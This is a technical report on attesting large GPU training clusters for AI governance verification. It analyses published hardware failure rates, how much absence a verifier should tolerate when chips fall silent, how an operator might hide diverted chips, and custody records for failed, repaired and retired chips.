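# Hardware failure in large GPU clusters and collective attestation that tolerates missing chips

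## What cluster attestation proves and why missing chips are a problem

In cluster attestation, a large group of AI chips gives an outside party cryptographic evidence of which chips the group contains and what state they are in. It extends *remote attestation*, in which a single device signs a report on its identity and configuration for a distant checker. Interest in cluster attestation comes mostly from proposals to regulate the training of the most capable AI models. Such training uses thousands of chips for months, and inspectors can count chips, which they cannot do with data or algorithms. But large clusters nearly always contain some broken chips, which may be unable to sign anything.

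The *operator* owns or runs the cluster and may want to break the rules. The *verifier* checks the evidence and does not trust the operator. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls these roles the Prover and the Verifier. It concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on data-center computation within a few years if they made a serious effort, including installing special verification hardware in the data centers.

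### Training clusters and the reasons to check them

A training cluster is a set of servers, or *nodes*, joined by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one model. Each node usually holds eight GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that frontier developers typically use more than 100,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which would fill more than 12,500 eight-GPU nodes.

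Most large training runs are synchronous. At each step every group of GPUs takes its own share of the training data and computes a gradient, a list of small corrections to the model's weights. The groups then average their gradients and all apply the same update:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

where w stands for the weights, η for the step size and g₁ to g_N for the gradients of the N groups. The next step cannot begin until the average exists, and the average does not exist until the slowest group has delivered. A large model also does not fit into one GPU's memory, so the members of a group divide the weights among themselves, and the loss of one GPU leaves a hole in the model. With ordinary software a single dead GPU therefore stops all the others. Such a stop is an *interruption*. Engineers replace the node, reload the last *checkpoint* (a saved copy of the training state)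 and continue. The membership of a big cluster changes all the time in this way, a process that distributed-systems researchers call *churn*.

A verifier might care which chips are in a cluster because several rules depend on how much computation went into a model. A 2023 United States executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act also contains a compute threshold. The total depends on how many chips took part, for how long and at what speed. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an operator who can omit devices may report its training selectively, so signed measurements of individual chips are of limited use until the verifier knows which chips were in the cluster.

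*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a form of compute accounting in which the operator keeps a registry of what its chips did and the verifier tests it. The operator then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates accounting for all use of known data centers from showing that there are no hidden data centers. If a chip leaves a known data center labeled "broken", accounting for it becomes part of the second task.

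### How one GPU attests

NVIDIA defines attestation as the cryptographic verification of claims about hardware and software. Its documentation leaves out much of the mechanism, which *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs from intercepted traffic between NVIDIA's software and an H100.

1. During manufacture NVIDIA burns a unique secret, the *device key*, into fuses on the chip. Only a security processor inside the GPU can read it. When the GPU starts, it mixes this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a further key, the attestation key, which will sign reports. The device key signs a certificate for the attestation key.

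2. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. It runs from the attestation key through the device key and two intermediate NVIDIA authorities to NVIDIA's root certificate, and each certificate carries the signature of the next authority up. The verifier substitutes its own copy of the root, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.

3. For each certificate the verifier asks an online NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked it. This is how a stolen or withdrawn key drops out of use.

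4. The verifier sends a random number, or nonce, that it has never used before, and the GPU must include it in its signed report. Without the nonce an operator could record a report on Monday, take the GPU away on Tuesday and replay the recording for the rest of the year.

5. The GPU returns a report signed with the attestation key. It contains 64 records, each with a cryptographic hash of some component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.

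6. The verifier fetches NVIDIA's signed reference values for the driver and firmware versions in question and compares them with the report. Any mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

Passing attestation shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU with approved firmware just responded. It doesn't show where the GPU is or what work it is doing. A failure doesn't always mean tampering. NVIDIA warns that permanently repairing faulty memory on some GPUs changes their measurements, which causes older drivers to reject a legitimate chip.

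In their threat model for this procedure, Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the host machine and may detach, reattach or remove GPUs. They place availability out of scope because anyone who controls the host can block service at will. This is reasonable for commercial use, where the verifier is usually a program acting for a cloud customer. A customer who gets no valid report sends no data and so loses no secrets. A verifier acting under a treaty is in a worse position, because a missing report may be the one that would have exposed a violation.

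### From one GPU to a cluster

*Collective attestation* means attesting a whole group of devices and reporting the outcome as one result or one list. NVIDIA's attestation service does both on a small scale. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, the first multi-GPU version dates from August 2024 and returns one overall result plus a separate token for each GPU or network switch. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* specifies that the overall result is true or false, and that each device's record includes an identifier and the outcomes of the nonce check and the comparison with reference values. Intel offers a service in the same format that accepts up to eight GPUs per request, the number in a typical node.

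The overall yes/no result covers only the devices whose evidence was submitted, so it doesn't establish that every device is present. If the operator submits evidence for seven GPUs out of eight and all seven pass, nothing in the format, as NVIDIA documents it, would force the overall result to be false. To notice that the eighth is missing, the verifier must compare its own list of expected devices with the identifiers in the individual records.

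In 2024, attesting anything larger than a server was an open problem. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel et al., 2024) noted that it would be useful to verify which chips belong to the same cluster. It listed remote attestation as unsolved for disaggregated machines (whose processors, memory and accelerators sit in separate boxes on a network) and for mixtures of different devices. It added that confidential computing, the protected mode in which GPUs attest, mostly did not extend across several accelerators.

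*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described multi-GPU work as unsupported in April 2026, but by June Asad and Grunseid (2026) had run eight B200 GPUs in one server with encryption on the links between them, as reported in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Training ran 10 to 13% slower than without protection. They did not measure traffic between servers. NVIDIA says that its Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends the protection across a rack of 72 GPUs. In a conference abstract, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) announced a multi-node solution but said it was a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one trusted system.

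Changes in membership have received less attention. *Composable Attestation* (Sun, 2026) proposes a general framework, built largely on trees of hashes, in which a new component can join without the whole system attesting again. O'Gara and colleagues come closer to addressing what happens when chips leave. They discuss a design that fixes in advance which chips may connect to each other, and observe that chips in large clusters fail too often for a set that cannot change. They list as an open question whether the permitted set can be updated securely when hardware breaks. Each update would start a new *membership epoch*, a period during which the attested list stays the same. As of December 2026, no published protocol for GPU clusters appears to specify how the verifier should treat listed members that do not answer.

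### Three claims that absence affects differently

"The cluster attested" can mean that the chips are genuine, that they belong to this cluster, or that a particular job ran on them. Missing chips affect the first claim least, because the procedure for one GPU verifies each chip independently. Even a missing chip's old report keeps some value. Because the device key never changes, a signature from last week still shows that a real GPU with that key existed then, although its firmware may have changed since.

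A chip's membership in the cluster is harder to establish and lapses sooner. A signature alone does not prove membership, because the operator could forward the verifier's challenge to a genuine GPU in another building and return its answer. Nertney and Gilson list such relay attacks, and the substitution of one component for another, among the remaining problems. There are partial remedies. NVIDIA's newest record format has an optional field that identifies the connections between a GPU and its switches, which a verifier could compare with the switches' own records. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires accelerators to authenticate each other before they exchange data. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes software that measures latencies inside the remote GPU and condenses them into a hashed summary that others can check without access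 to a GPU. All of these require the chip to respond. When it stops responding, an *attestation gap* begins, a period without valid evidence in which the verifier can only presume that the chip is still in the cluster.

The claim that a job ran on certain chips requires the most evidence. Reuel and colleagues describe it as knowing which chips trained a model and for how long. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure processors beside the chips that would issue receipts for the data each chip processed. A verifier could combine these receipts into a history of the finished model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) has the verifier hash and timestamp all traffic in and out of the data center, so that it can later ask the operator to match its declared work to the record. Missing chips weaken the claim whether or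 not they worked on the job. If they did, the verifier's total for the job is too low, and if they did not, their hours may have gone into an undeclared job.

Synchronous training gives the verifier some evidence about GPUs that don't report. If a job set up for 800 GPUs continues at full speed while 16 of them return no reports, either spares have replaced those 16 or they are still working. This is an inference from how synchronous training works, and software that can move a running job onto fewer GPUs would weaken it.

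### The dilemma of silent members

In a hypothetical cluster of 100 nodes and 800 GPUs, two nodes return no valid report.

Suppose the verifier requires all 100 nodes to answer. If each node is independently out of service 2% of the time, the probability that all 100 answer is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. An honest operator would therefore fail about 87 of every 100 checks. Inspectors who followed up these failures would nearly always find broken machines, and would probably stop looking carefully. If a failed check also halted the work (a *fail-closed* rule, whereas a *fail-open* rule lets work continue), the cluster would rarely run.

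Suppose instead that the verifier accepts 98. The *quorum*, the minimum number of members that must attest, is then 98, and the *absence allowance* is two. The operator can now declare two healthy nodes broken and use their 16 GPUs for anything, and the verifier will receive the same 98 valid reports as before. This gives the operator 11,520 unobserved GPU-hours in a 30-day month, which is little compared with frontier training. But an allowance set as a percentage grows with the cluster. Two percent of 100,000 GPUs is 2,000 GPUs, which is close to the scale Baker and colleagues think oversight should target, thousands of chips over several months. Allowances at different sites may also add up, since Scher and Thiergart expect that several groups of around 5,000 chips could carry out one large training run together.

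Real failures also use up the allowance for missing nodes, so the operator can safely divert only as many nodes as those failures leave room for. If it diverts two of 100 nodes and a third breaks, only 97 answer and the alarm goes off. A more reliable cluster therefore leaves more room to cheat. A list of the nodes that answered constrains the operator more than a count does. A count of 98 out of 100 every day for a month could mean that the same two nodes were missing throughout or that a different pair was missing each day, and only the list distinguishes these cases. An operator who knows this can rotate the missing nodes, though that is less convenient.

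The verifier cannot tell why a chip is silent. The chip may be broken, or it may be working but cut off by a failed cable, switch or host. The operator may also have blocked its replies or be using it in another building. The verifier receives no reply in each case. Signatures can prove that a chip works but not that it is completely dead, because a completely dead chip cannot sign anything.

Evidence that a chip has broken therefore has to come from outside the chip. One source would be a *custody record*, the history of a single chip from installation through failure and repair to retirement. Physical measurement might be another. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checks what a GPU runs by recording its current with a probe clamped to the power supply. The paper cites earlier work by Gargiulo and Kulp that distinguished training from other activity with 97%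 accuracy on unfamiliar model families. By extension, a GPU that returns no report while drawing the current of a training job is not broken, though the probe can't help once somebody has removed the GPU.

The allowance an honest operator needs depends on how often nodes fail in real clusters and how long they stay out of service.

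## Failure logs from large training runs

Most of the evidence on how often nodes fail comes from companies that train large models and publish what stopped their jobs. These logs usually count interruptions, which don't always put hardware out of use. *Leto* (2026), for instance, separates failures after which training resumes on the same GPUs from those that first need a reset, repair or replacement. To compare clusters of different sizes, engineers divide the number of failures by *node-days*. A node-day is one node in service for one day, so 10 nodes running for 100 days make 1,000 node-days.

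### Meta's research clusters and the Llama 3 run

Meta's engineers followed two research clusters, RSC-1 and RSC-2, for 11 months. The clusters hold about 24,000 A100 GPUs between them. RSC-1 had 6.50 failures per 1,000 node-days and RSC-2 had 2.34. From a rate like this one can project how long a synchronous job will run before a failure stops it:

mean time to failure = 1 / (number of nodes × failure rate per node)

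A failure in any node stops the whole job, so the nodes' failure rates add up. A job on 16,384 GPUs uses 2,048 nodes, and at 0.0065 failures per node per day it fails 13.3 times a day, or once every 1.8 hours. On 131,072 GPUs, eight times as many, the interval shrinks to 0.23 hours, or about 14 minutes. Meta published the same two projections, so it evidently used the failure rate of the less reliable cluster. At RSC-2's rate, the interval would be 5.0 hours for the smaller job and 38 minutes for the larger one.

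The formula assumes that all nodes fail independently and at the same constant rate. This assumption doesn't match later logs, in which a few bad nodes often cause a large share of the problems.

The best-known log, published in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), covers a single job in which Meta trained a 405-billion-parameter model on 16,384 H100 GPUs. Over 54 days, the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for firmware upgrades and similar work. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours. Across 2,048 nodes, that is 3.8 per 1,000 node-days, between the rates of the two research clusters. If the job ran on fewer GPUs for part of the time, the true rate was somewhat higher.

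Meta attributes about 78% of the 419 interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Its table of causes lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, but 148 of 419 is 35.3%. The error carries over into the text, which gives the share for all GPU problems as 58.7%, while the counts give 64%. The 78% also seems to leave out 35 interruptions from network switches and cables, because the rows for GPUs, host machines and maintenance already add up to 77%. A verifier would want to include those 35, since a failed switch can stop healthy GPUs from responding.

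### A job on 32,000 GPUs

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, or roughly one every 2.6 hours across the whole job. The paper's table of causes lists 678 interruptions but not the period it covers. If the rate and the table cover the same stretch of training, it lasted about 73 days.

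The table below compares these causes with those of the Llama 3 run. It corrects the Llama 3 percentage for faulty GPUs and combines the smallest rows.

| Cause | Llama 3 run, 419 interruptions | 32,000-GPU job, 678 interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 (17.2%) | 155 (22.9%) |
| Devices on the server's PCIe connections | not listed | 122 (18.0%) |
| Communication timeouts | 7 (1.7%) | 61 (9.0%) |
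| Faulty GPU | 148 (35.3%) | 50 (7.4%) |
| Software bug | 54 (12.9%) | 48 (7.1%) |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 (7.6%) | 42 (6.2%) |
| Operating-system kernel fault | not listed | 39 (5.8%) |
| System reboot | not listed | 38 (5.6%) |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 6 (1.4%) | 37 (5.5%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8.4%) | 36 (5.3%) |
| Solid-state drive | 3 (0.7%) | 30 (4.4%) |
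| GPU on-chip memory (SRAM) | 19 (4.5%) | 8 (1.2%) |
| GPU system processor | 17 (4.1%) | not listed |
| Everything else | 26 (6.2%) | 12 (1.8%) |

Faulty GPUs fell from the most common cause of interruptions to the fourth. Salpekar and colleagues credit earlier work on specific faults and the "aggressive isolation" of GPUs that malfunction. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor, became the most common cause. Memory interruptions fell slightly, from about 0.65 to 0.53 per 1,000 node-days, although the percentages suggest an increase. They rank first because interruptions from faulty GPUs fell much further, from about 1.3 to 0.17.

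The PCIe devices are a new problem. Some were drives with a firmware bug that stopped them accepting writes. Others were GPUs that reported uncorrectable errors, unusually many correctable errors or parity mismatches. An operator's fleet can therefore develop a major cause of failure that was almost absent from the previous log.

Only seven hosts caused the 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent data corruption, in which a chip computes wrong results without reporting a fault. Investigations took several hours to several days. In one case the engineers found that 32 neighboring parameters, out of two trillion, had suddenly jumped to enormous values, and used their position in the model to identify the server that held them.

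### Smaller clusters and newer hardware

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the infrastructure company Lablup, covers a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs in 63 nodes, on which a Korean consortium trained a language model in late 2025. The cluster had 17 recorded failures over 55 days, or 4.9 per 1,000 node-days. Five were faults in NVLink, the connection between GPUs inside a server. Two were memory errors, two were GPUs that had lost their connection to the server, one was a GPU execution error and two were unreachable machines. The paper lists the remaining five as "others", a category that includes nodes that had only slowed down.

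Seventeen events are too few to show that B200s fail more often than H100s. If failures are independent, a count of 17 is compatible with any true rate from about 2.9 to 7.9 per 1,000 node-days, and the Llama 3 rate is within that range.

New kinds of hardware can fail much more often at first. *SIGMA* (2025), from Microsoft Research, describes a cluster of what it calls early-life accelerators, chips whose software and fault reporting had not yet matured. The engineers counted 5.52 disruptions a day with more than 1,600 of these accelerators in service. Assuming eight accelerators per node, that is up to 28 per 1,000 node-days, about seven times the Llama 3 rate. Many jobs failed within 5 to 20 minutes, while still loading data or a checkpoint, which suggests that some nodes were already defective when the jobs began. Within a few months, the same team had runs of more than 79 hours on 2,048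 accelerators without an interruption. At the initial rate per accelerator, a run of that size and length would have been interrupted about 23 times.

| Cluster | Period | What the operator counted | Rate per 1,000 node-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta RSC-1 | 11 months | failures | 6.50 |
| Meta RSC-2 | 11 months | failures | 2.34 |
| Llama 3 run, 16,384 H100s | 54 days | unexpected interruptions of one job | 3.8 |
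| Meta job, about 32,000 GPUs | not stated | interruptions of one recurring job | 2.3 |
| Lablup, 504 B200s | 55 days | failure events | 4.9 |
| Microsoft, over 1,600 early-life accelerators | initial deployment | system disruptions | up to 28 |

The failure rates at Meta and Lablup's partners, across four generations of cluster, are within a factor of three of each other. On 2,048 nodes, these rates mean between about 5 and 13 failures a day. Some other logs cannot go into the table. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, analyzes 99 failures in a large reinforcement-learning deployment, but warns that its percentages describe how recovery went and do not measure how often failures happen.

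### Fifty minutes or eighteen

Salpekar and colleagues measured 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 server-days on the 32,000-GPU job. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs, or 12,500 servers, would have 28.75 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes. Yet they expect a failure every 18 minutes at this size. That is 80 failures a day, or 6.4 per 1,000 server-days, nearly three times the rate they measured.

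In the introduction they call the 18 minutes an estimate from their studies, in the discussion of scaling they call it production data, and in the training efficiency calculation they call it an assumption. They don't derive the figure or reconcile it with the 2.3. RSC-1's old rate of 6.50 would give 17.7 minutes, but nothing in the paper indicates that they used it. Their one full-scale experiment was short, and they caused its failure themselves by killing a group of GPUs, so it could not have supplied a natural failure rate.

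The difference affects their main result. They calculate that with a ten-minute stall every 18 minutes, ordinary synchronous training does useful work only 44% of the time, compared with 80% for their method. With the same stall every 50 minutes, ordinary training would also reach 80%.

Other estimates for 100,000 GPUs fall between the two. *From Detection to Recovery* cites an estimate of roughly 30 minutes from the research group Epoch AI, which matches the Llama 3 rate. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) repeats an estimate that network links alone would cause the first failure in less than half an hour if each link lasted five years on average. With one link per GPU, that assumption implies 4.4 link failures per 1,000 node-days, more than ten times the rates recorded at Meta and Alibaba. Switches and cables caused about 0.3 interruptions per 1,000 node-days in Meta's Llama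 3 run and 0.1 in its 32,000-GPU job. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) quotes Alibaba's figure that 0.057% of links between servers and their switches fail in a month, which is about 0.15 failures per 1,000 node-days with eight links per node.

The 50-minute figure is better supported for a verifier planning for 100,000 GPUs, because it comes from a measured rate in the largest job with a published log. It still assumes that a cluster three times the size, spread over several buildings, would be as reliable per node. A careful verifier might plan for both estimates, 29 and 80 failures a day.

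### How far a verifier could rely on such logs

All these numbers come from the party that a verifier would be checking. Lablup cannot release its raw data because of contracts, and outsiders can correct the error in the Llama 3 table only because Meta printed the counts beside the percentages. The companies wrote for other engineers, and no rule depended on the result. Under an agreement with an absence allowance, however, an operator would gain from reporting more failures than it had. It might also be hard to find a witness to a failure. Only three of the 419 unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run needed significant manual intervention, so the main evidence for most of them is probably what the operator's own software recorded.

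A verifier could use error data published by universities and public laboratories to judge whether an operator's claims about failures are plausible, but it would need data on the same chips under a similar load. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) uses two and a half years of error data from Delta, a supercomputer with A40, A100 and H100 GPUs. On Delta, GPU memory went more than 30 times as long between errors as the rest of the GPU hardware, whereas memory was the leading cause of interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. The two findings may not conflict, because the Delta study counted errors and Meta counted stopped jobs. Some NVLink errors on Delta, for example, did not stop the affected job. Error rates also differ between chip models. *Leto* cites a production study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s.

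The definition of a failure can change a cluster's measured failure rate by more than a factor of two. Lablup's engineers counted failures over their 55 days in several ways. The GPU driver recorded 10 error codes that identified the node and the time, a rate of 2.9 per 1,000 node-days. Counting each time the cluster went down gives 14 events and a rate of 4.0. The 17 failure events give 4.9, and counting every node that failed gives 21 and a rate of 6.1. The training software recorded 23 runs that ended abnormally, one for every 56.2 hours of training, which is a rate of 7.1 for the 60 nodes that a run used. None of these counts is wrong, so an operator could choose among them if an agreement set an allowance from "the failure rate" without defining it. Counts vary even more across companies. According to Borrill, ByteDance counted 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures in three months.

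Even the operator does not know the cause of many interruptions. In the 32,000-GPU job, 61 interruptions were timeouts in NCCL, NVIDIA's library for moving data between GPUs. A timeout means that an exchange did not finish, often because of a fault elsewhere. Another 77 were kernel faults and reboots, and Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge that kernel problems may have come from either hardware or software. They attribute 78% of all interruptions to hardware, but the categories that clearly name hardware, together with maintenance and data corruption, add up to only 72%, so the 78% must include some of these uncertain cases.

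Finding the faulty server is easier than finding the cause of the fault. In test jobs with about 1,500 injected failures, a diagnostic tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time and narrowed the search to a few candidates in the other cases. A verifier could reasonably ask for the name of the faulty server each time a job stops, but requiring a confirmed cause each time would fail honest operators. In Lablup's cluster, 11 of the 21 node failures came without an error code that would have located them automatically, and four were never explained.

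These logs also include failures that a verifier might not detect. A GPU that has become slow or occasionally computes a wrong number can stop a training job and still sign a valid attestation report, as can a GPU whose job crashed because of a software bug. Software bugs and corrupted results account for 85 of the 678 interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job, and a verifier would probably not have detected most of them.

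Chips can also miss an attestation without the training log recording an interruption. Optical links "flap", meaning that they drop out and then recover, sometimes within milliseconds. An industry projection that Borrill reproduces assumes 300,000 hours between flaps of an optical part, compared with 10 million hours between permanent failures. A flap at the wrong moment could make the verifier miss a reply, while the training software tried again and logged no interruption. Administrative mistakes have the same effect. On Lablup's cluster, some nodes stayed out of the pool for hours after a hardware replacement because nobody had renewed their GPU licenses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* mentions an NCCL bug that kept network card failures from appearing as errors. The interruption rate is therefore a rough guide to how many attestation gaps begin each day, and it could be too high or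 too low.

Honest operators also take working nodes out of a job. Lablup's engineers examined 224 multi-node sessions over 73 days and found that three of the 63 nodes accounted for more than half of all exclusions. Operators often kept a suspect node out by giving it a small job of its own. For one of the three nodes, these jobs filled all of its time away from the main run. To a remote verifier, this looks just like diversion. The verifier would have to check the small jobs too or require that excluded nodes stand idle.

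Finally, a failure rate measured in one quarter may not hold in the next. On one of Meta's research clusters, the rate varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 node-days within a year. For a cluster of 2,000 nodes, that means between 5 and 35 failures a day. An allowance of 35 would let an operator pass off up to 30 healthy nodes a day as broken when the rate is low, while an allowance of 5 would cause weeks of false alarms when it is high. Part of the variation came from new health checks, which exposed faults that were already there. Because the operator chooses the tests, it could justify a larger allowance by testing its nodes more strictly and truthfully reporting a higher failure rate.

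## Records of failed, repaired and retired chips

After most interruptions, the same chip goes back to work once the training software restarts or an engineer resets the GPU or reboots its server. A fresh signed report then closes the gap in attestation. Longer absences are harder to check, because a chip that is with the vendor for repair, or in storage awaiting a decision, sends no reports for days or weeks, and neither does a chip that the operator has diverted.

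### How many failures end in a repair

*Leto* cites two figures for failures that engineers can resolve without repairing or replacing hardware. Across 19 large production jobs at ByteDance, restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures. In a study with 256 GPUs, restarting the training processes could resolve 73%. In a typical case, an uncorrectable memory error kills one program, the driver blocks off the damaged section of memory, and the GPU can run a new program without a reset. A flapping network link can also hang a job while leaving the hardware usable.

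The other 77% of failures in the ByteDance figure may not all have needed new parts. They could include software bugs, GPUs that only needed a reset, and cases where engineers replaced healthy machines to save time. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), moving a job to new machines can bring faulty ones into it, so the company's engineers apply code changes on the machines already in use. A verifier should expect some replacement machines to drop out soon after they arrive.

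*From Detection to Recovery* records 17 failures in its 504-GPU cluster. The GPU driver assigned an error code to 10 of them, and NVIDIA specifies a standard first remedy for each code.

| Fault | Failures | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink error | 5 | Reset the GPU |
| GPU system processor not responding | 1 | Reset the GPU |
| GPU lost its connection to the server | 2 | Reboot the server |
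| Memory error confined to one program | 2 | Restart the program |

None of the ten needed a new part as a first step, although the paper elsewhere lists lost connections among faults that need vendor support. The device key survives all of these remedies.

Actual hardware failures are probably rarer than interruptions. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 2 to 5% of nodes have a hardware failure each month. The failures in Meta's logs, which include software and file system faults, work out to between 7 and 20 per 100 nodes a month. If both rates held for the same cluster, about 10 to 70% of interruptions would involve failed hardware. The comparison is rough because the numbers come from different operators, and a hardware failure may need only a new cable.

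The most useful published figure on GPU replacements comes from *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024). Engineers swapped GPUs about three times as often on RSC-1, the less reliable of Meta's two research clusters, as on RSC-2. RSC-1's failure rate was 2.8 times RSC-2's, so a failure seems to have led to a swap about equally often on both. If this holds elsewhere, a verifier could compare an operator's failure reports with the vendor's shipments of replacement parts. It could then ask for an explanation from an operator that reports three times as many broken nodes as a similar cluster but receives no more parts. The clusters compared would need to do similar work, because Kokolis and colleagues suspect that heavier GPU use on RSC-1 raised both its failure rate and its swap rate.

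### Nodes that fail repeatedly

Kokolis and colleagues use the term lemon nodes for servers that repeatedly cause jobs to fail but that routine checks and repairs do not catch. The engineers set their criteria from 28 days of records, using signs such as repair tickets, distinct error codes and lost jobs. They identified 40 lemon nodes, 24 on RSC-1 and 16 on RSC-2. The 24 made up 1.2% of RSC-1 but affected 13% of its daily jobs. With lemon detection in place, the share of large jobs that failed fell from 14% to 4%.

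The engineers traced only 28.2% of the causes to GPUs and at least 46% to other parts of the server or its network connection, such as memory modules, network cards and power supplies. The rest, PCIe faults and failed diagnostic tests, may or may not have involved a GPU. So when a lemon node stops responding, most or all of its eight GPUs probably still work. A verifier could ask the operator to move them to a healthy server and have them sign there. The verifier would then have to trust the operator's account of far fewer missing chips.

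Other absences have no confirmed fault behind them. More than 85% of the 40 suspected lemon nodes later failed a test, so up to six may have passed every test. Meta's users had excluded many nodes from their own jobs, but these exclusions correlated only weakly with failures. In the B200 cluster, three of the 63 nodes accounted for over half of all exclusions. The main job there used 60 nodes, so at least three always sat out, even if all 63 were healthy. One node was left out for 393 hours, apparently only because the scheduler had not picked it, and its operators gave it other work for only 4% of that time.

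It is therefore normal for the same few nodes to be missing repeatedly, and an operator could use this pattern to hide diverted chips. But repairs should change the pattern, so if a node keeps disappearing after several repair tickets, the verifier has a reason to inspect it in person.

### The custody record of one chip

No published procedure appears to exist for tracking a broken AI chip from failure to disposal. The steps below are inferred from how GPUs attest and how operators repair them. They assume the verifier can apply seals, visit the site and receive records directly from the vendor.

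1. The operator installs the GPU, which answers a fresh challenge. The verifier records its device key, its position and the serial number of its server. If the verifier wants a way to recognize the chip after it dies, such as photographs or a tag fixed to the package, it should collect this now, while the chip can still prove which one it is.

2. The GPU falls silent. Its last signed report dates the start of the gap to within one reporting interval. At Meta, software checks every node every five minutes and keeps a failed node out of service until it passes all the checks. A verifier could ask for such results as they appear, before the operator knows which absences it will have to explain. A dead server may produce no results, however. Some of Meta's node failures have no failed check attached to them, probably because the node could no longer respond.

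3. The operator looks for the fault. The evidence at this point is mostly the operator's own error codes and test results, and even these can be missing. In 57% of the PCIe failures on RSC-1, the GPU driver had not logged the error code that normally goes with a lost GPU. Li and colleagues describe a six-level scale for Huawei's chips, on which a level 1 fault needs no action and a level 6 fault leads to complete isolation of the chip. A verifier could save its physical inspections for the highest levels. If the GPU can still sign, the verifier should also demand one last report just before removal.

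4. A technician removes the GPU and places it in a sealed container, ideally in view of a camera. The seal shows that nobody has exchanged the contents since, but it can't show that the right chip went in. For a GPU that could sign until the last moment this is a small problem. For one that died earlier, the verifier has to compare the part with the photographs or tag from installation.

5. The operator sends the GPU to the vendor, which confirms its arrival directly to the verifier. A receipt that only repeats the serial number on the label is weak evidence. The vendor may be able to read the chip's identity with equipment that the operator lacks. If it can't, its receipt proves only that a dead chip of the right model arrived.

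6. The vendor repairs the GPU or scraps it. A repaired GPU answers a new challenge with its old device key, and its record continues. For a scrapped one, the verifier needs proof of destruction that covers the chip itself, because destroying the board around it proves little. If the chip could not sign and carried no tag, even an inspector who watched the destruction would know only that some chip is gone.

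7. A replacement arrives with a new device key. The verifier opens a second custody record, links it to the first and begins a new membership epoch.

Because the device key is burned into the chip, re-enrolling a repaired chip normally means accepting the same key again. The verifier could suspend the key on its own list when the operator declares the chip broken, and lift the suspension once the vendor has confirmed the repair and the chip has answered a challenge. Permanent revocation through NVIDIA's online service would suit only scrapped chips, because a mistaken revocation would shut a healthy GPU out of every service that requires attestation.

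Revoking a chip's key has a limited effect on an operator who falsely reports the chip as scrapped. If the chip turns up in a cluster that checks for revoked keys, its attestation report fails and reveals the false record. But the chip can still compute, and an operator who trains a model in secret has no reason to let it attest.

### Repairs that change several identities

Technicians often replace a larger unit than the part that failed. Many servers mount eight GPUs on one board. If the vendor replaces the whole board because of one faulty link, eight device keys leave the cluster and eight new ones arrive. If engineers instead replace the server but keep its GPUs, the old keys appear under a new server serial number. A custody record should therefore follow the chip and list the server as an entry that can change.

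Kokolis and colleagues expect NVIDIA's GB200 systems to change the unit of repair from a server to a rack. Such a rack can hold 72 GPUs, so one bad GPU might take 71 working ones out of service. The verifier would still have some evidence, because the working GPUs can sign until the rack shuts down and again wherever it goes for repair. If they do not sign at those times, the one broken GPU does not explain the missing signatures.

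Operators may also leave dead chips in place to avoid shutting down a rack. Li and colleagues built a system for this situation, though for serving models to users, not for training. The failed chip stays in the machine and may never rejoin, while the remaining chips continue without it. Recovery took 10.2 seconds, compared with 83.1 seconds for a full restart. Leaving the chip in place also helps with custody, because an inspector can find it in the position where it last signed.

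Replacements that arrive early cause a different problem. Vendors sometimes ship a new part before they have received the broken one, to shorten the outage. In the meantime the operator holds more chips than it has places for. If the new chip simply takes over the old one's entry in the list, the old one vanishes from the verifier's books while it is still in the building. The verifier can avoid this by keeping both and checking a balance:

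chips registered = chips attesting + chips silent in place + chips under seal + chips with the vendor

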